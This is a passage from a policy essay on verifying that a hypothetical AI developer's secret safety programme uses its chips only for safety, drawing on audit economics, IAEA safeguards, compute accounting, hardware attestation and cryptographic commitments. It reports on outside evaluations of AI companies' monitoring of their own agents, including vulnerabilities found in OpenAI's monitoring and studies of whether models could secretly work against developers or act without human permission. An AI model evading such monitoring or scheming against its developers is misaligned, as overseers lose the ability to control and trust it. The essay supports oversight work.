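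Critics had other reasons to be unconvinced. In the Interesting People mailing list's *technical review of the Slipjack algorithm*, an anonymous contributor thought the five reviewers were at best cipher designers and asked whether any of them specialised in breaking ciphers. One reviewer, David Maher, was also working on an AT&T telephone device that used the chip. Many opponents objected to law enforcement having any access, and no finding about the cipher's strength could address that objection.

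A claim that a programme serves only safety is much harder to review than a cipher. The hypothetical team's work changes daily, whereas the Skipjack cipher stayed the same throughout the week, and its designer could explain all of it in a three-day meeting.

### When the audited company picks the auditor

The government chose the Skipjack reviewers for a single job. A reviewer that wants a company's business again next year has a reason to please it. An experiment in India measured the effect of this incentive.

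Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. For most plants, that was less than the cost of taking the readings properly, and auditors were apparently skipping some of them.

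For two years the researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on an alternative. They took 473 plants in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat fee, which J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* gives as 45,000 rupees.
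- Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and a suspicious number of readings fell just below it. For particulates (soot and dust), 59 per cent of plants were over the limit, but ordinary audits reported only 7 per cent as over it. The new system made false reports of compliance 80 per cent less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement wasn't due to better firms taking part.

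The plants also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the fall at 28 per cent. Its *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* describes how Gujarat later reformed its audits.

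Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Other evidence from the second year, though, suggests that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

Still, the figures can be used to estimate how much a bad audit should reassure an outsider. If 59 plants in 100 are over the limit and auditors cite 7, about 88 per cent of the plants over the limit pass. If a review of the invented programme had the same pass rate, a clean report would raise an outsider's confidence only from 70 per cent to 72. If changes like Gujarat's cut the pass rate by 80 per cent, to about 18 per cent, a clean report would raise confidence to 93 per cent. The two reports could be identical, so a reader would need to know who had chosen and paid the reviewer.

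One of the changes would be harder to copy, because a chip that did product work on Tuesday shows no sign of it on Friday. An engineer can measure a chimney again a week later and expect a similar reading, but anyone repeating a check on how a chip was used has to rely on the same log.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers also need to know how thorough the review was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI developers. Miles Brundage was also the lead author of the 2020 report on verifiable claims. Several of his co-authors on the 2026 paper have an interest in seeing more audits because they work for organisations that review AI companies, but they are candid about what each level would miss.

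| Level | Access | Methods | Time and rough cost | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Use of several versions of one system; a few internal documents | Tests for dangerous abilities; interviews with key staff | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Undisclosed systems or training runs; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to models' internal workings; samples of logs; records of who gets which chips; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests; comparing its decisions with its policies | Months; $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs; problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
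| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models; detailed computing logs; authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring; compute accounting; review of major decisions as the company makes them | Years; several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring system or the hardware; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, for several independently chosen teams, with inspections at short notice | Hardware and cryptographic checks; rewards for whistleblowers | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

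Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as very uncertain. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 would be achievable within months. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but thought both might be ready in 2027 with early investment.

An AAL-1 audit adds little support to the claim that a secret programme serves only safety, because the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) gives an example. METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 and became more confident that its test results weren't misleading after OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist". People who rely on such an assessment are therefore partly relying on the company.

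An AAL-2 auditor of the invented developer would see the chip allocation records and could interview product staff and the closed team. It would probably catch a careless diversion, such as a security team borrowing the model and logging the jobs under its own name. But the auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it and that the parts it samples are typical, so the developer could well pass if it kept the 500 diverted chips out of the records. Nobody has measured how often this would happen, but a pass rate of 60 per cent for developers trying to hide a diversion seems plausible.

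At AAL-3 the auditor tracks computing power across the whole company, but the paper's example of an AAL-3 finding rules out only undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. The 500 chips are half a per cent of the developer's total, so a training run on them could easily be smaller than that. Only AAL-4 is meant to withstand determined deception and find fairly small hidden jobs, and nobody can yet audit at that level.

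An auditor with any level of access cannot tell from computing logs whether a member of the closed team has passed on a result in conversation, but might hear about it by interviewing the right person.

An audit can also be thorough without addressing whether the programme serves only safety. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms. A developer could do well on all four while using its safety team's chips to train a product. They also warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's best-known system and misses a riskier one. A reader who wants to know whether the programme serves only safety should therefore check that the report covers that question and names the programme.

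If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to assume the worst, as financial auditors sometimes do. An auditor can do this better than the public can, because it can hear the company's reason in confidence and judge whether it makes sense.

### What a redaction statement covers

A reviewer usually has to leave some of what it saw out of its public report, and readers can't tell whether the missing parts matter. In a redaction statement, the reviewer says publicly whether they do.

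METR studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored them. The companies could decide which of that information became public, but they had no right to approve the report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, except where it notes otherwise, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions".

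METR also comments on companies' redactions of their own reports. Anthropic let METR read the full version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, and METR (2026) assessed the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's reasons for them. For another Anthropic report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that METR saw five passages that the public version omits and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

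In a redaction statement, a reviewer who has seen the original report can tell readers whether the developer removed a dangerous method or an embarrassing log, which readers can't tell from the blank space alone. But the statement covers only what the reviewer saw. If the invented developer never handed over the log for the 500 chips, the reviewer could truthfully say that nothing important was missing. To establish completeness, meaning that nothing undeclared exists, a reviewer needs some independent way of finding out what the developer has, such as compute accounting.

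METR acknowledged that its 2026 study mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It explained that its work depends on good relationships with them. METR needs the companies to give it access again, which gives it some of the same incentives as an auditor in Gujarat, even if it doesn't necessarily need their money. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* quotes METR as saying that it took no payment from OpenAI for its August investigation of the attack on Hugging Face.

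The companies could also leave the study at any point before approving the use of their information, and METR would not have announced it. This alone doesn't make a clean report less credible, but it can keep bad findings from the public. The problem is worse if a developer can quietly leave one review and try another. Suppose a diverting developer has a 10 per cent chance of passing each review. With five independent attempts, its chance of getting at least one clean report is 41 per cent, and an outsider who sees only that report should be 85 per cent confident that the developer isn't diverting, rather than 96 per cent. A developer could prevent this by announcing each review before it starts.

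### Three weeks inside OpenAI

Some outside reviewers now work inside AI companies. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, each sent one researcher to test how well OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, according to CNA. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

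The researchers found several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring system. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected its working safeguards, but they hadn't checked the fixes, so readers have only OpenAI's word that those vulnerabilities are gone.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. These terms are worse for readers than those of METR's earlier study. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports the reviewers' explanation that they hadn't designed the pilot to make the system fully transparent to the public. A good argument for limiting transparency is that a detailed account of how to escape monitoring could help someone do it.

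METR's terms later in August were better. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens by stating that, apart from exceptions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

### What "employee-like access" turned into

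In September Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On 16 November the company named four organisations for the first phase, each with its own subject:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.
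- Transluce will assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, as ITPro reports.

Apollo published the most detailed terms for such a review, which thezvi quotes in a newsletter. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, which will include any questions they couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask them to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

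The rule on conversations with staff is stricter. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. If an engineer at the invented company told a reviewer with these terms about the 500 chips, the public might learn that the developer had refused to confirm something, but not what it was.

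Critics thought the arrangement fell well short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

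OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that they have a way to get official statements about what they learn informally.

The choice of interviewees matters a great deal when a reviewer is checking a claim that a programme serves only safety. Suppose four of the invented team's 50 members know about a diversion. A reviewer who picks ten people at random has a 60 per cent chance of interviewing at least one of the four, and with 20 people the chance rises to 88 per cent. If the developer draws up the list and leaves those four off, the chance is zero, even if the reviewer interviews all 46 of the others. A member who knows about the diversion may also not mention it in an interview.

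What the reviewers assess matters even more. Thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They cover how models behave and whether OpenAI can detect misbehaviour. These questions are important, but a developer could do well on all of them while diverting its safety team's chips, so four clean reports would provide hardly any evidence that a safety programme serves only safety.

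### Anthropic's arrangement

Anthropic announced broader access on 15 October. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish assessments of the company's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

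Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what they cover. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (a model's basic design) are off limits. There are good reasons for all three exclusions, but the third would make it harder to check whether a programme serves only safety. If the hypothetical closed team discovered a better design and the company used it in its next product, some of the best evidence would be in the architecture, which the reviewer couldn't see.

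METR is the only reviewer with this much access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes two lower tiers. Reviewers in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. A reader who sees a claim of independent expert review should ask which tier the expert was in, because a report that needs the company's permission is more likely to be published if it is favourable.

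In negotiating the terms, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. That fear has some basis. METR's *Updates* (2026) includes an August notice that attackers had stolen one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

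Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thought the comparison worked against Anthropic. He says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners and have had their practices examined for decades, whereas six people would struggle just to keep up with the documents. Krell's company sells security services, but his point about numbers is hard to dispute. Bank examiners also work for a regulator with legal powers, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

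By early November METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment and one on AI systems that automate research. Both assess a document that Anthropic wrote. A review of whether a secret programme serves only safety would have to start from the company's records, because a developer isn't likely to report other uses that it wants to hide.

### Making reviews compulsory

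Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own reviewers, and experts told Reuters that this made them doubt the reviewers' independence. A law could take that choice away from developers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their published safety frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. But developers can still choose their evaluators, and they don't have to hire any. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a yearly independent audit from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

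Gujarat's audits were compulsory from the start, but the plants still bought the results they wanted. So a law that only required the invented developer to get an audit might achieve very little. Brundage and colleagues propose that, from AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company should pay the auditor. They also want a body that oversees the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, like the one Congress set up in 2002 for auditors of public companies.

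A regulator could combine these ideas with the Gujarat reforms by assigning the invented developer an accredited reviewer at random, paying the reviewer from a levy on all developers, and sending a second team to recheck a fifth of the computing jobs the reviewer had sampled. Random assignment would help less while only a handful of organisations can do the work, since each would soon get the same companies again. Expense would be a weak objection, because the closed team's 10,000 chips cost about $175 million a year to run at $2 an hour each, and a $1 million audit would add less than 1 per cent to that.

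## Can exclusive use be shown without revealing the research?

An outside reviewer has to see secret research and then ask the public to trust a summary of it. Ideally, the hypothetical developer could prove where its chips and results went without showing anyone the research. Governments have worked on a similar problem for decades, because a country with nuclear reactors has to convince its rivals that it uses the reactors only for peaceful purposes.

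### Correct and complete

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programmes. According to its training slides, inspectors check a country's declaration for correctness, to show that nobody has diverted the nuclear material listed in it, and for completeness, to show that the country has no undeclared nuclear material.

Inspectors check correctness mostly through bookkeeping. A plant declares how much material it started with, received and sent away. Inspectors work out how much should be left, measure what is there, and use seals and cameras to tell whether anyone moved it between visits. Measurements always have some error, which matters in a large plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1 per cent, 80 kilograms could go missing unnoticed. The agency assumes that about 8 kilograms could be enough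 for a bomb.

Inspectors can't tell from a state's records whether its declaration is complete, because a secret plant doesn't appear in them. Iraq's declared nuclear material was under inspection while the country ran a covert weapons programme, which the IAEA uncovered only in 1991, according to a timeline by the U.S. Department of Energy (2021). An article in the IAEA's bulletin recounts that the IAEA responded with Programme 93+2, a plan to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1995 the IAEA's governing board reaffirmed that existing agreements covered both, but inspectors still needed more access than those agreements gave them.

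The board approved a model for a further agreement, the Additional Protocol, in May 1997. A country that adopts it must declare all its nuclear fuel activities and open more places to inspectors, as another IAEA document explains. Inspectors can then compare the declaration with satellite images, trade records and traces of dust from buildings, and ask about anything that doesn't match.

If the agency finds a country's declarations correct and complete, it draws what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material there remained in peaceful activities. It can then inspect less sensitive sites less often, as the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* explains. This gives an honest country a reason to accept wider access.

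Even so, the agency often can't draw the broader conclusion. In 2024, 137 countries had both kinds of agreement in force. The IAEA drew that conclusion for 75 of them, and for another 61 it could vouch only for declared material. A 2026 European Union statement still puts the number of broader conclusions at 75, with 63 evaluations unfinished. In May 2025 the agency reported that Iran had not credibly explained undeclared nuclear material at three sites, and that this significantly obstructed efforts to verify that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful.

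The claim that the invented programme serves only safety requires both correctness and completeness. Correctness would mean that its 10,000 chips ran the safety experiments in the log. Completeness would mean that there were no other experiments, no extra copies of the model and no undeclared uses of the results. The IAEA's experience suggests that completeness is much harder to establish, and that even a favourable conclusion is a judgement by well-informed inspectors rather than a proof.

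### What inspection gives away

Wider access can also harm whoever grants it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, modelled two states. One can secretly build up its weapons, and the other can respond by doing the same or going to war. An agreement has to make cheating visible enough that the first state won't risk it. But inspections can reveal the first state's weaknesses, which the second could exploit. If every inspection thorough enough to deter cheating also reveals too much, no agreement will last, even if both states would be better off with one.

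Coe and Vaynman argue that this happened in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Its leaders had nothing to hide, but they obstructed the most intrusive inspections because they believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Some outsiders mistook the obstruction for proof of guilt. The inspections never convinced the world that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes, which contributed to the war in 2003.

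The invented developer could face the same trade-off with its competitors. Suppose a legislature wants at least a 60 per cent chance of detecting a diversion, and the developer will accept losing secrets worth up to $50 million. If the access needed for that chance would leak secrets worth $200 million, the two can't agree, even if the developer is honest. A method that gave the same chance of detection but leaked secrets worth only $20 million would make an agreement possible.

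This trade-off is worse for some technologies than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that how bad it is depends on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use (distinguishability) and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology (integration). If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is also widespread, a close look reveals secrets about many other things. Vaynman and Volpe applied this framework to 24 military technologies.

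| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Uses easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: few technical obstacles to agreement | Warships: agreements that relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Uses hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

Nuclear inspections can be intrusive because reactors are fairly isolated from the rest of a country's economy and armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear technology, but they mentioned no security risk beyond the civilian nuclear industry.

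Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the "dead zone", the bottom right of the table. AI safety research probably belongs there too. Much of it is dual-use, and a system that automates safety research could work on capabilities instead if somebody changed its benchmarks. The rest of the company uses the same kinds of chips, software and models, so an inspector who saw enough to rule out diversion to capabilities work could also learn a lot about the company's next product.

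The invented developer could, however, make inspection less revealing by moving the closed team's chips to a separate building, with their own network and copy of the model. Inspectors could then examine that building thoroughly without seeing much of the rest of the company. The programme would be more like a nuclear plant, where the uses are still hard to tell apart but close inspection is tolerable. A legislature can also require access that no country could demand from a rival, so Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism about treaties may not fully apply to companies. But separating the chips would not establish completeness, because the team's results could still turn up anywhere in the company.

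### Counting the computing power

Most of the recent proposals for checking how people use AI chips are about agreements between governments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem much as the IAEA does. Inspectors would verify that declared uses of computing power were as described, and that there were no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. The report covers work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, which includes the closed programme as a whole but not a diversion of 500 of its chips.

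Compute accounting is one way to look for undeclared work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which a data centre's operator keeps a register of what its chips did, lets someone verify it, and then shows that too few chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) are left over for a violation. An inspector could check an entry by rerunning part of the job and comparing the results, but only on computers that both sides trust, which the paper calls "a tall order".

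The accounts don't have to reveal what the team discovered, since the inspector mainly needs totals and a sample of jobs. Their weakness is the margin of error. The invented developer has 100,000 chips, and its closed programme uses 10,000 of them. If the accounts are accurate to within 3 per cent of the total, the use of 3,000 chips can go unseen, equal to nearly a third of the programme.

The margin is much smaller if the inspector can meter the closed programme separately.

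| Accuracy of the accounts | Chips that could go unseen in the whole company | Chips that could go unseen in a separately metered programme |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3,000 | 300 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 500 | 50 |

At 3 per cent, a diversion of 500 chips would be well within the margin for the company but outside the margin for the separate programme. Moving the programme's chips to their own building would therefore make diversion easier to detect, as well as protecting other secrets.

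An inspector could also compare the accounts with physical measurements. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the power supply of one AI chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A monitoring program learned what the current looked like when the chip was idle or running a finished model, and flagged anything different. It detected all 188 hidden training episodes in the main test, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

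This result is promising because the sensor reveals little about the research and doesn't depend on the operator's own logs. But Kimpson tested only one chip with a very small model, and the method needs an honest recording of permitted work for comparison. At the same false alarm rate per chip, the closed programme's 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The test also only distinguished training from other work. The closed team trains models too, and nothing in the experiment suggests that current measurements could distinguish training for safety from training for a product.

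Even perfect accounts would show only where the computing power went. The claim of exclusive use would be false if the product team used the results, even if every chip-hour had gone to safety experiments.

### Proving which program ran

Hardware attestation can give an inspector better evidence of what a particular chip was doing. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the machine starts, it calculates a hash of each layer of software, from the start-up code to the application. A hash is a short string of characters that almost certainly changes if the software does. The chip signs the hashes with its key, and a checking service compares them with those of the approved software.

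Attestation can show that an approved program ran on a genuine chip while keeping the program's data private, but not why somebody ran it. If the approved software is a general training program, its fingerprint is the same whether the data comes from the safety team or the product team. The developer could have inspectors approve a narrower program that accepts only certain safety tests, but researchers change their code constantly, and someone would have to read each new version.

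Attestation on 9,500 chips is also no evidence about the other 500. A developer would need it on every chip, and not all chips support it. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, says Google's own AI chips did not yet support it in late 2025. Baker and colleagues say that some of these security features are already common, but that using them for verification raises unsolved technical problems. For example, inspectors may not trust the companies that supplied the chips.

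A secure enclave combines attestation with a sealed-off area of a processor, where a program can use data that even the computer's owner can't read. Two organisations can agree on a program, each put something secret inside the enclave, and receive only the program's result.

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a very small trial. It used GPT-2, which anyone can download, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential test.

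A researcher first wrote the evaluation using invented versions of the model and data. Both organisations then read and approved the code, the enclave received the real files through an encrypted channel, and the researcher got the result. The process took 28 minutes. The transfer and computation took just over a minute, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though everyone was on the same call. The trial didn't hide the model's architecture, and Trask and colleagues warned that larger clusters of chips could leak information through the timing of their communications.

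*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a 2026 trial with real secrets, in which Google DeepMind let outsiders test a Gemini Flash Lite model in an enclave. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and Google couldn't see their questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and says the evaluators used unreleased questions from Singapore's AI safety institute and from MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. The enclave ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators had to rely on attestation to be sure that Google couldn't look inside.

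Both trials tested how a model behaves, not what a company did with it. But the hypothetical developer could put its secret job log into an enclave, and an inspector could supply a confidential list of signs of product work. An approved program would count the matches and release only the number. This would protect the research and stop the developer from preparing for the inspector's checks. The program would miss the 500 diverted chips if the developer had left them out of the log.

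### Proof without the evidence

A zero-knowledge proof is a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a common illustration, a colour-blind friend holds a red ball and a green ball and thinks they are identical. The friend hides them behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Someone who can see the colours can always say whether the friend swapped them, while someone who can't has to guess. A guesser has a one in two chance of being right each time, and less than a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. The friend becomes convinced that the balls differ without learning which is red.

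The developer could also use cryptography to prove a claim about its job log without revealing any entries. It would publish a fingerprint of the log and prove that the entries labelled as safety work account for all of the programme's computing power. Unlike an enclave, this method requires trust only in the mathematics and the software, not in a chip's manufacturer.

The method can prove a sum over a log much more easily than it can prove that a large training run happened as described. Producing a proof generally takes far more computing power than the original calculation, so proving an entire run of that size is not yet practical. Policy papers also use "zero-knowledge" more loosely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an example of zero-knowledge access to chips' activities: special hardware that checks what a chip is doing without leaking sensitive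 information.

Even a flawless proof about the log would not show that the log is accurate. If an engineer labelled a product experiment "robustness testing", the totals would still add up and the proof would be valid. Somebody has to check the records against what people did, and for now that mostly means talking to them. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes the most ready to use of their six methods, though they are unsure how well either would work. They think states could probably get around the chip-based and sensor-based methods until much more research is done.

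### Sealing the records now and opening them later

A developer that can't show its records today could commit to showing them later. Each day it would calculate a fingerprint of the closed programme's logs, access lists and internal papers, and publish only the fingerprint. A random number mixed into the calculation would prevent guessing, so the fingerprint would reveal nothing about the contents. The developer would open the records on a fixed date, or when a court ordered it. Anyone with access to the records could then recalculate the fingerprint and see whether the developer had altered them since publishing it.

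The developer can open its records in parts. It can fingerprint each log entry, combine the fingerprints in pairs, and keep pairing the results until only one is left. To show that one entry out of a million was in the original log, it needs to reveal only that entry and about 20 other fingerprints. A court could therefore examine 300 randomly chosen jobs without seeing the rest. The developer could also open its access lists after a year and its descriptions of methods after five, when they would be less useful to competitors.

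*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more demanding version in which the operator doesn't choose what to record. Devices on every cable into and out of a data centre would fingerprint all the traffic. An auditor would receive only the fingerprints, but could later pick any of them and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility for checking.

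The design is for data centres with around 100,000 chips, the number the invented developer has. Nobody has built the device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. If installed around the closed programme's building, the device would record a copy of the model on its way to the product team, but a researcher could still leave remembering how a training method worked.

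Delayed disclosure mainly deters a developer from altering its records. Once it has published the fingerprint of a log that includes product work, it can't later remove that work and pass off the edited log as the original. Delayed disclosure also gives employees a reason to be careful, since they know someone may eventually read what they recorded.

It can't deter everything:

- A manager can agree to a diversion in conversation and never make a record.
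- An engineer can write a false entry, which the fingerprint will preserve as faithfully as a true one.
- A developer can delete the records, because nobody can reconstruct them from a fingerprint.
- A developer can prepare an honest log and a clean one, fingerprint both, and open whichever suits it.

The last two problems have partial remedies. The developer could leave an encrypted copy with a court or archive, and publish its fingerprints in a single numbered series, with a requirement to open them all. An agreement can also treat failure to produce records as a violation in itself, which Baker and colleagues mention as an option for states that refuse to cooperate. Missing and false entries are harder to deal with and require another source of information, such as a sensor or a witness.

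A long delay also weakens the deterrent. Diverting 500 chips for a year is worth about $8.8 million. If opening the records gives outsiders a 50% chance of discovering the diversion, an immediate penalty must exceed $17.6 million to deter it. If the penalty comes five years later, and the developer values each year 90% as much as the one before, it must exceed about $30 million. For a developer that expects AI to transform its business and values each year only half as much as the one before, the figure is about $560 million. The legislature might also grant the exemption from its reporting rule long before anyone opens the log.

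If the work is classified, the company can't promise to open the records at all, because the government decides when to declassify them.

### Evidence short of proof

The closed team could provide some evidence without new hardware or a long wait by demonstrating a result while keeping the method secret. Suppose it says it has found a way to make models resist jailbreaks. Outside testers could attack two versions of a model, one with the method and one without, and publish how often they succeeded against each. The result would be hard to fake if the testers didn't know which version was which and the developer hadn't seen their attacks in advance.

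This would be good evidence that the team does safety work, but much weaker evidence that it does nothing else. A team that diverted 500 of its 10,000 chips would still have 9,500 to produce something impressive. If 80 per cent of honest developers and 60 per cent of those diverting chips could give such a demonstration, seeing one would raise an outsider's confidence in the exclusivity claim from 70 to 76 per cent.

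Vaynman and Volpe suggest that when a technology is in the dead zone, governments may do better to watch how others behave than to limit what they possess. Outsiders can watch a developer's products in the same way. If the closed team is working on long-running agents and the company's next product is suddenly much better at long tasks, outsiders have a reason to ask whether the two are connected. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that such evidence arrives only after the event.

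If the same researchers have published good safety research before, their claim to be doing more of it in secret is easier to believe. Comparable public work also gives outsiders a rough idea of how much computing power safety research needs. The training attempts in the Anthropic fellowship study of automated safety researchers used about 800 chip-hours in total, not counting the computing power that ran the agents. The closed programme's 10,000 chips use that many in about five minutes, and nearly 88 million in a year.

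The hypothetical team may be working with far larger models, which would easily explain a big difference in computing power. But if it demonstrates only results that others have achieved with a thousandth of its computing power, outsiders can reasonably ask what the rest was for. It might have been diverted to work other than safety, or used for a year of experiments that failed, as MIRI's private research largely did. A reviewer with access to the job log could find out which.
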